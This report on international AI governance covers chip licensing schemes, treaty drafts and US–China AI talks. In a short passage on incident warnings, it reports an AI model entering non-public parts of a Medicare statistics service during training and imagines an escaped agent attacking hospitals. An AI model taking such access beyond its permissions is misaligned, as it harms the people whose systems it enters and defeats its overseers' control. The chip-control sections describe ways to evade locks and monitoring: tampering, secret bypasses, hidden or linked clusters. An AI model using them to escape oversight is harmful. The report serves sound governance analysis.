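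Galileo cost far more than its planners expected. In the early 2000s they estimated that it would cost about €3.4 billion to develop and deploy, with private investors paying a large share. Talks with the investors collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the cost. By 2020 it had budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller system that corrects GPS over Europe. The first services started in December 2016, about 17 years after the Commission's proposal.

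The United States had objected to Galileo partly because the Europeans planned to put their secure signal on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal. In a battle, American forces could not have jammed one without jamming the other. In June 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to keep those signals apart and to use a common design for their open civilian signals. Neither gained any control over the other's satellites, and each could still jam the other's signals locally. But the common design made it easy for manufacturers to build receivers that used both systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users probably didn't notice, because their phones kept using GPS.

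### Is there a Galileo for AI?

A president can break Washington's promises to its allies, but the 2007 decision offers a way around this weakness. Buying satellites without the feature was more convincing than Clinton's announcement because no later order could restore it to them. Congress could similarly ban remote shutdown mechanisms in exported AI chips. An American developer could also install a finished model in an allied government's own data centre, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, and would then be unable to turn it off. This would protect the ally from a sudden cutoff, but the developer could no longer stop the model for safety reasons, and thieves would have another copy of the weights to target. The Pentagon faced no such trade-off with GPS, because there was no risk of an accurate civilian signal escaping anyone's control.

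Building a European alternative would also be harder for AI than it was for satellite navigation. The Commission thinks Europe's chips, cloud and AI need €422 billion, roughly 40 times the Galileo budget. A frontier model can fall behind within months, while a navigation signal accurate to a few metres stays useful for decades. A new frontier developer may also make existing ones more dangerous by adding to the pressure to race, a problem that a second set of satellites does not create.

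The 2004 agreement may be easier to imitate because it made a second supplier useful without requiring joint control. If AI developers adopted common ways of connecting their models to other software, the French hospital could switch suppliers when one failed. Unlike GPS and Galileo, which should give the same location, two models can answer the same question differently, so the hospital would still have to test the replacement on its own work.

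Galileo also gave Europe its own power to restrict access to satellite navigation. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission barred the country from the most sensitive work on Galileo's secure service, which British companies had helped to build. The British government considered building a national system at a cost of several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020.

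## Chips that need several parties' permission

Several parties can jointly control AI chips that need their continuing permission to run. Since 2024, researchers have worked out in some detail how to build this requirement into hardware, though mostly on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, places hardware off-switches at the research and development stage.

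### The operating licence

Much of this work builds on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The paper proposed putting a security module, a small protected circuit, in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and a current operating licence.

The licence is a short message that names the chip and an expiry date. The manufacturer or a regulator signs it with a private key. The module checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. If no new licence arrives in time, the chip stops or, in some versions, slows down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an operator could bring in the licence on a physical drive, so the chip needs no internet connection.

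In this basic version, whoever signs the licences has sole control of the off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps that arrangement, with a central authority that grants each chip a budget of calculations and can refuse to renew it.

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues described a shared "start switch" for risky training runs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Several parties would control the switch through votes or vetoes. It resembles the code locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, except that several parties would hold the codes. They called the idea speculative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which the chips would begin a training run only after every party had approved that run. This could block a dangerous new model without interrupting models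 already in use, such as one in a hospital.

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors and can restrict the chip's work. A licence might need the signature of one government, a majority of a group, or every member of the group.

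David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted chips to enforce agreed rules by themselves, without ever reporting to anyone. The four flexHEG researchers, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not do this. For example, a chip cannot distinguish people looking for software flaws to repair from people looking for flaws to exploit. Because people would still have to make some of the decisions, it matters who signs.

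### A three-of-five licence, step by step

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan jointly license the chips in Lyon that run the French hospital's model, and any three can renew a licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a suitable request and countdown. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give code for counting signatures. Together they would work like this:

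1. Each member generates its own pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the factory, which stores all five public keys in the chip along with the number three.
2. When the chip needs permission, it generates a nonce, a long random number for one-time use. The data centre's operator sends the nonce to the five members.
3. Each member decides whether to approve, perhaps after checking who owns the chip and where it is. Members that approve sign a licence containing the nonce and the amount of use they allow.
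4. The operator collects at least three signatures and delivers them to the chip.
5. The chip checks them against its stored public keys, counting each member only once. It also checks that the nonce is the one it generated, so the operator cannot reuse an old licence.
6. The chip adds the permitted amount to its usage allowance, which falls with every operation. It stops when the allowance reaches zero.

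The members could instead split a single private key into shares, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. The standard method uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 2x + x². Each of the five members receives one of its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three members can work out the parabola and find its value at x = 0, which is the key. Two members learn nothing about the key, because parabolas through their two points can have any value at x = 0.

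Anyone who chose the parabola would know the secret, so each member draws a random parabola and sends every other member one point on it. Each member then adds up its points, and the sum is its share of a combined parabola that nobody has seen. To sign a licence, three members use their shares to produce partial signatures, which combine into an ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key. Real systems use very large numbers. The chip needs to store only one public key, but it can no longer identify which members signed.

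A chip could stop working even when nobody objects to renewing its licence. In Petrie's design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut in Lyon, the hospital's model would stay off until three governments had signed new licences.

If Japan withdrew, three of the remaining four members would have to agree, so two refusals, rather than three, would stop the chips. If three members withdrew, the remaining two could not renew any licences, and every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Petrie and Aarne would let the members change the list of signers through an update that itself needs enough signatures. That works only if the chip can replace its stored keys, but Petrie's later design wires them in permanently to prevent tampering. Splitting the key avoids this problem, because the remaining members can issue new shares of the same key that do not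 combine with Japan's old one. But any three members who secretly kept their old shares could still sign licences together.

### When nobody signs

The licence makes a chip stop unless it has permission. Designers could do the opposite and let it run until enough members order it to stop. With five members, the rule and the default together determine who has a veto:

| Rule | Fewest members who can keep the chips running | Fewest members who can stop them |
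| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 1 can renew | 1 | 5 |
| 3 must renew | 3 | 3 |
| 4 must renew | 4 | 2 |
| All 5 must renew | 5 | 1 |
| 3 must order a stop | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 must order a stop | 1 | 5 |

If four of the five members must renew, any two can halt everyone's chips by doing nothing, and if all five must order a stop, any one can keep a dangerous system running the same way. When the required number is three, the two defaults give the members equal power, as long as everyone votes. But suppose two members support the hospital's renewal, one objects and two can't be reached. The chips stop if three members must renew, but keep running if three must order a stop.

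A more basic weakness of a stop order is that the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the order. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider a licence that needs renewal to be the only reliable remote off-switch. Members who want to make stopping difficult would do better to keep the licence and require fewer signatures on it. *International Security Applications*, the flexHEG report on international use, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough.

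Under that rule, the EU could keep the hospital's chips licensed even if the US objected. But any other member could also keep a system licensed that the rest considered dangerous. A safety stop would need unanimity, and members who judge independently would fail to reach it in most emergencies (see "How separate switches produce a race").

Refusing to renew licences is also a slow way to stop chips. If licences last a week and come up for renewal on different days, half the chips will still be running three and a half days after the members refuse. Shorter licences would speed up a stop but leave less time to restore a broken connection, and Petrie recommends licences that last days. A data centre would therefore still need an ordinary switch to stop an AI agent that is attacking someone now.

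The default does not have to be the same for all computing. Delaying a new training run interrupts nobody's service, so requiring several signatures to start one does less harm than requiring them to keep a hospital's model on. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that would apply when a chip's licence expires. The chip would still run small jobs and models that authorities had permanently approved. A hospital could therefore keep using an approved model, but nobody could withdraw the permission if someone later found a dangerous flaw in it.

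### Agreeing on new rules

FlexHEG chips could also enforce common rules, such as a cap on the size of training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which a few major powers must all sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after about three months so that chip owners have to install updates. If the powers cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them can extend the old rules.

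Without extensions, any one power could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. It would have the most reason to refuse if it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, since only its rivals' chips would then stop.

If one signature is enough to extend a set of rules, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three powers, two could coerce the third. Chips could also prove which version of the rules they are running, but a government could claim that some chips had been lost and keep using them under the old rules. The report also suggests keeping each government's signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent conflicting approvals.

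A simple vote on new rules would be less likely to deadlock, but major powers are unlikely to accept one, according to the report. Under a three-of-five vote, a majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The United States and China would each probably insist on a veto.

### Trusting the designer and the factory

A chip with a hidden flaw could let its maker escape the rules or shut down a rival, so the members would all have to trust the design. They could publish it, or develop it together and make each engineer justify every choice. Countries that cannot work together could each supply a processor and let the chip run only when the outputs match. Any one supplier could then sabotage the chip by making its processor produce a different output. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors, in which two matching outputs override the third.

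The members would also have to check that factories built the approved design. One proposal is to physically examine one chip in every thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000), but if someone had altered 100, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling would help against secret training of a frontier model, which takes far more chips than that. It would protect much less well against theft of a model's weights, for which one compromised chip may be enough.

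### Tampering and stolen keys

Chip owners keep the hardware in their own buildings, so they have plenty of time to tamper with it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one disables the chip at once, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits. Such enclosures already protect some cryptographic devices, but an AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let escape. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

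Petrie's later design scatters thousands of small security blocks through the chip instead of relying on a single lock. Each block checks its own licences and performs some task that the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The design defends well against someone cutting into the chip, but any mistake in a block's design would be repeated in every block, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs.

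*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed the hardware security of leading companies, and that fixing a flaw in the chips themselves could mean replacing millions of them.

A secret bypass could be worse than having no locks, because the country that found it could race ahead while the locks still held back its rivals. *International Security Applications* works through an example in which winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning, which a large head start could provide. The report therefore argues that an agreement that only monitors chips would probably be more stable than one that locks them, since the other side could respond as soon as it detected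 cheating.

Sharing the signing power protects against theft, because a thief with two of the five keys cannot issue a licence. With a single signer, as in Nvidia's warning about remote switches, one theft would be enough. But if an attack destroyed three of the five keys, the chips would stop permanently. Backup copies reduce that risk but give thieves more copies to steal. A three-of-five rule is a reasonable compromise because it survives the theft or loss of any two keys.

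### Chips outside the scheme

Even perfect locks on new chips would not control the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

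Manufacturers might be able to add licences to some existing chips through a firmware update. CNAS suggested doing this first for chips exported to places where smuggling is common. But firmware locks are easier to break than purpose-built ones, and owners would have to install the update. The flexHEG researchers also considered adding the monitoring processor to existing machines, for instance in the card that connects a chip to the network. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the chip.

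New locks on chips take years to have much effect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for buyers to agree on security features with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigning the leading chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore take full effect between late 2030 and the end of 2034. CNAS similarly estimated 18 months to four years for the engineering, not counting the time needed to replace old chips.

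A country that makes its own chips could also leave the scheme by producing them without locks. Few countries could do this, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today. But Huawei makes chips openly, and an American-led scheme without China would leave Chinese chips unlocked. Buyers who disliked foreign control would then have a reason to choose them.

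### Who would have to agree

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technology. That seems to understate the technical problems, but adoption would certainly be hard. Nvidia and other designers would have to build the locks into their chips, and the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which host much of the supply chain, would have to support the plan. Chip companies would prefer one international standard to different rules for each market. CNAS also proposes rewarding them with better access to export markets, including lower-risk customers in China.

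AI developers would pay more for computing. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate an extra 1 to 2% normally, 5% if the law required it, and 20% with strong political backing. In return, developers could prove that they were keeping to a limit without revealing how they train their models.

The United States would give up the most, since it can now restrict chip exports alone. It would gain some control over chips after their sale and, if China joined, a say over Chinese training runs. For Beijing, a licence it helps to sign is better than the secret American switch it suspected in Nvidia's H20. But if China's signature alone could renew licences for chips in China, Washington would gain no power to stop those chips. If both signatures were required, each government could shut down the other's AI. *International Security Applications* compares such a mutual veto to the threat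 of sabotage, but without physical destruction. Beijing would also have to put the same locks in Huawei's chips.

Smaller countries could share a vote as a bloc, which would give them more say over AI than they have now. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes funding early trials in public services, including national health systems, where it predicts the fewest political drawbacks. Hospitals seem a poor place to test these chips, because the chips stop working if a signature doesn't arrive.

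France would gain some protection if the EU could renew licences for European chips by itself, but only against the chips being shut off. The American order of June 2026 was addressed to Anthropic, so a European signature would have kept the machines in Lyon running but would not have restored access to Fable 5.

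## Treaty proposals and the US–China talks

Governments would need a treaty before they could share control of chips, and researchers have drafted treaties that go much further. The most ambitious would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from training more capable AI, possibly for decades. The two countries have so far agreed to far less. In September 2026, they promised to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

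### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI in November 2025, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. The four authors point out that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that regulators would never accept such odds from the nuclear industry. They are more pessimistic themselves, and think developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

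The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with power over AI development. MIRI wants the Council to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly, but wants nearly every country to join the agreement. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but left everyone else free to continue.

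The main limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Under these limits, nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

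Members would also have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its top speed, would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24, so it wouldn't be much of a threat on its own. MIRI doesn't think voluntary registration would work, because some owners would refuse and governments would suspect each other of hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites, at least until chips with reliable built-in controls became available.

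The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring, though it would allow work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview those researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

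A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would also gather their own evidence, since neither is likely to trust the other or an international body completely. This evidence would help more with detecting a violation than with deciding how to respond. As long as the Council has only two members, neither can outvote the other. If China accused an American company of a violation and the United States denied it, China would have to act alone or drop the matter.

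Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members could escalate to disrupting its project. This would be the kind of sabotage discussed earlier, but used to enforce a published rule.

### Building the switch and deciding to use it

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Barnett and Scher distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI internationally, from a "Halt", the later decision to use them. A government that considers extinction unlikely might still want the switch as insurance. MIRI's draft agreement would impose a halt as soon as it took full effect, but MIRI also describes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

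Agreeing on monitoring first and leaving the decision about a halt for later makes the first step easier to accept, but that step still has drawbacks. A register of data centres is useful to saboteurs, and monitoring gives whoever runs it some power over the chip owners, even if no one ever orders a halt.

Limits designed for one stage of AI development may also be inadequate for the next. The draft mostly restricts training, which would not be enough once a dangerous model existed, and its authors say that controlling inference would take more invasive measures. If the employees who worried about OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are right, dangerous models already exist, and the draft's training limits would not stop either company from continuing to run them internally.

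### An inspection agency

A less drastic proposal would let companies keep developing frontier AI under international inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Once a project passed a threshold of capability or compute, the agency could inspect it, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security".

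The real IAEA has no such power over the plants it inspects. Its inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone missing, and its board of 35 governments can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency that could restrict the release of an American model would be much more powerful than the IAEA, which would make it harder for Congress to accept.

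*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes a version that relies more on national governments. National regulators would assess and approve large training runs, and an International AI Agency would check that their rules met a common standard. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Any order to stop would therefore come from the national regulator, and its government could prevent it. The agency could respond by withdrawing the country's certification, which would cut off future chip imports but leave the dangerous model running.

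The offer of chips should appeal to countries that have none of their own. It is less likely to persuade China, which has held back approved Nvidia chips to build up its own industry. It also puts little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. If Washington broke the rules, the other members could hardly threaten it with a shortage unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to cut off its supply chain.

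### A joint laboratory

Governments could also put all frontier development in one place. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, although CERN publishes its results and doesn't stop anyone else from doing physics. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secure laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The paper doesn't address how to get governments to accept this.

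The laboratory would have no legal competitors, so its board could stop frontier development worldwide by halting the laboratory's work. No other proposal gives one body such a complete off-switch for new models. The board's voting rules would determine who could block a stop, and the United States and China would probably fight over those rules more than anything else.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, suggests learning from the satellite consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964. The American member began with 61% of the votes, enough to block important decisions but not to make them alone, because they needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Most of the world eventually joined, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation. China might do the same if Washington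 had most of the votes in an AI laboratory.

Belfield's paper includes a laboratory that the United States would run with its allies. This would keep American and Chinese engineers from working on the same model weights, which either country could steal before leaving the project. But without China, the laboratory would become one side in a race. MIRI objects to building any such laboratory now because it argues that an international body knows no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. However, it mentions a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt.

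### What each party would gain

| | MIRI draft | Inspection agency | Joint laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could order a stop | Members, under limits the Executive Council can change | National regulators | The laboratory's board |
| Who could block it | The United States or China | The government of the country concerned | Any group with enough votes |
| Appeal to the United States | China stops too | American companies keep their lead | A large share of the votes |
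| Appeal to China | The American lead stops growing | Legal access to better chips | Access to American research |
| Appeal to smaller states | Security and access to AI infrastructure | Access to chips | A share of the benefits |
| Appeal to companies | Rivals stop spending on new models | One common standard | Contracts to supply the laboratory |

The United States is the hardest to persuade in every case, because it is ahead. MIRI admits its draft would give up the American lead, but hopes that leaders who understood the danger would accept this. That is a lot to ask of a president who has said the main thing in AI is to beat China. An American government might find a halt more attractive if it expected to lose its lead anyway, but by then China would have less reason to agree.

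Companies' interests are more mixed. OpenAI's leaders proposed an inspection agency, and one set of rules would be cheaper to follow than 20. Under the MIRI draft, developers could keep earning money from existing models without paying to train new ones. But their investors bought shares expecting much better models, and Nvidia would lose many of its customers. A joint laboratory would take away the developers' most valuable work.

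### Could a country cheat?

A government trying to break the MIRI agreement could link clusters small enough to be exempt from monitoring. A hundred of them would cost about $50 million and, if linked without losing speed, would reach the banned 10^24 operations in 18 days. In practice, training over long-distance connections is slower, and foreign intelligence might notice the purchases or the traffic between sites. Still, a limit on each site does little unless someone also watches for groups of sites working together.

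At monitored data centres, inspectors would first have to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one, which is becoming more difficult. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and generating those attempts is inference, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Inspectors would need to find out whether anyone was using the results to update the model's weights.

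A country could also leave the agreement and start training openly. MIRI acknowledges that letting data centres keep operating gives others little time to respond. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. MIRI kept the chips in its proposal so that people could go on using today's AI, and it relies on monitoring and determined enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

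An inspection agency would have the same difficulties with secret projects and would have more legal projects to watch. Compliance would be easier to check with a joint laboratory, since any frontier training elsewhere would be a violation. But a single theft from the laboratory could give a government the most advanced model in the world.

### Too much power in one body

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, monitors would track chips, approve training runs and watch researchers. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. Narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse.

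This reply is convincing for anyone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon. Someone who expects slower progress would be weighing real surveillance now against a concentration of power that might never happen. Smaller countries can also object that the safeguards would come from the two governments that run the Council. The European politicians who resented Washington's off-switch in June might not feel much safer if Washington shared it with Beijing.

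The joint laboratory would concentrate power the most, because its board would control both the only frontier models and the ban on making others. A country with a majority on the board could use those models against the other countries. An inspection agency would have much less power to abuse.

### What a halt would cost

Under the MIRI draft, the French hospital could keep its model but might wait decades for a better one. Patients would lose any treatments that more advanced AI would have helped discover, and nobody can say how many would die as a result. MIRI replies that specialised AI could continue to improve, and that a 10% chance of extinction outweighs the loss.

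The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a halt would reduce the risk. Even a large sacrifice looks reasonable if the risk is one in ten and a halt removes most of it. The case for waiting decades is weak if the risk is one in ten thousand, or if researchers would learn little about alignment without more capable models to study. A shorter halt would require less sacrifice, and the authors think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on solving alignment in that time.

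An inspection agency would require much less sacrifice, since most projects would continue. But it would depend on inspectors recognising a dangerous model in time, which MIRI doubts they can do.

### When better methods need less compute

Any limit on training compute gets weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the factor at about six.

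Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations today. If nobody restricted research, it would come within reach of smaller and smaller projects:

| Operations needed | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24, the draft's limit | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 × 10^23, a year's work for 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10^22, the limit for unmonitored training | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

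At either rate, a limit meant to last for decades would fail within ten years. Progress can also come suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their compute were usually too high. California's AI safety law uses the same threshold to define frontier models, so a limit set at that level would not have covered them.

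MIRI considers the ban on research necessary for this reason. Kaplan's post also offers some support for controlling chips, because it calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of large models. Past rates of improvement are probably higher than researchers could achieve under a halt, because they previously had more compute every year.

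The research ban is still the least certain part of the plan. Interviews with known experts would not reveal what AI systems were discovering on their own, and a new algorithm can be small enough to email. Governments could instead limit capabilities directly, which would cover models regardless of how much computation their training took. But inspectors can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, while they can count operations during training.

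### What the two governments agreed in September

The US–China talks on AI began as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying the first exchange took place during a round of economic talks in the United States that September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials there proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

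The two governments announced the outcome after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers it in three sentences. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

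The White House text, which Stan quotes, is almost identical but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, instead of "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference seems harmless here, but it could matter if the two sides later had to define which systems an agreement covered.

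Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what either side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

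### What a warning can do

If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and began attacking American hospitals, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident and tell Washington which internet addresses to block. Washington could ask Beijing to shut the agent down. But the channel gives neither government power over the other's systems. Only the company or the Chinese authorities could stop the machines in China, and the published terms don't require Beijing to stop them or even to send a warning.

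A warning could still prevent a war, because without one, American officials might see an attack coming from Chinese servers and assume that the Chinese army was behind it. But they would have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose could blame a runaway model.

Governments can only warn about incidents they know of, and it was companies that noticed the July break-in at Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it's not clear that this would have counted as an incident, or that Washington would have known in time to warn anyone.

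Cold War agreements offer a way to fill this gap. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An AI version could list a few events that always require a warning, such as an AI agent attacking another country's hospitals or power grid. The warning would still depend on the other side taking the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

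### The November meeting

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

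Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This official Chinese account does not mention military AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under the second, narrower version, a general would have to approve an invasion, but a drone might still choose its own targets once the fighting began.

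The leaders published no joint text that would settle the question. Having a human "involved" could mean anything from studying the evidence for an hour to pressing a button when a computer recommends it. The promise would also be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the new agreement would apply the same principle to conventional forces, at least for major operations. It would not give either side a way to stop the other's weapons.

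### What they left out

The published terms do not limit training or the number of chips, and they do not provide for inspections. They also do not require either country to test its models or have an off-switch for them. Export controls remain a separate dispute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

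Other governments are not part of the channel. If an American model attacked French hospitals, the French government would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington. The Chinese and American militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not connect it with AI.

### Could the talks lead to more?

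Some analysts think regular contact is worth having even if it produces no treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold them back. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even with a channel for warnings, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless both share criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond.

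The staged version of the MIRI agreement also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so the dialogue could serve as its first step. The later steps would be much harder. Each side gives up little by exchanging test methods, but registering data centres would expose the sites to attack, and limiting training would mean giving up an advantage.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain the country leading in AI, so Wang's call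 doesn't prove that Beijing would accept inspectors. Kratsios's statement rules out an international authority more clearly than it rules out a narrow deal between the two countries.

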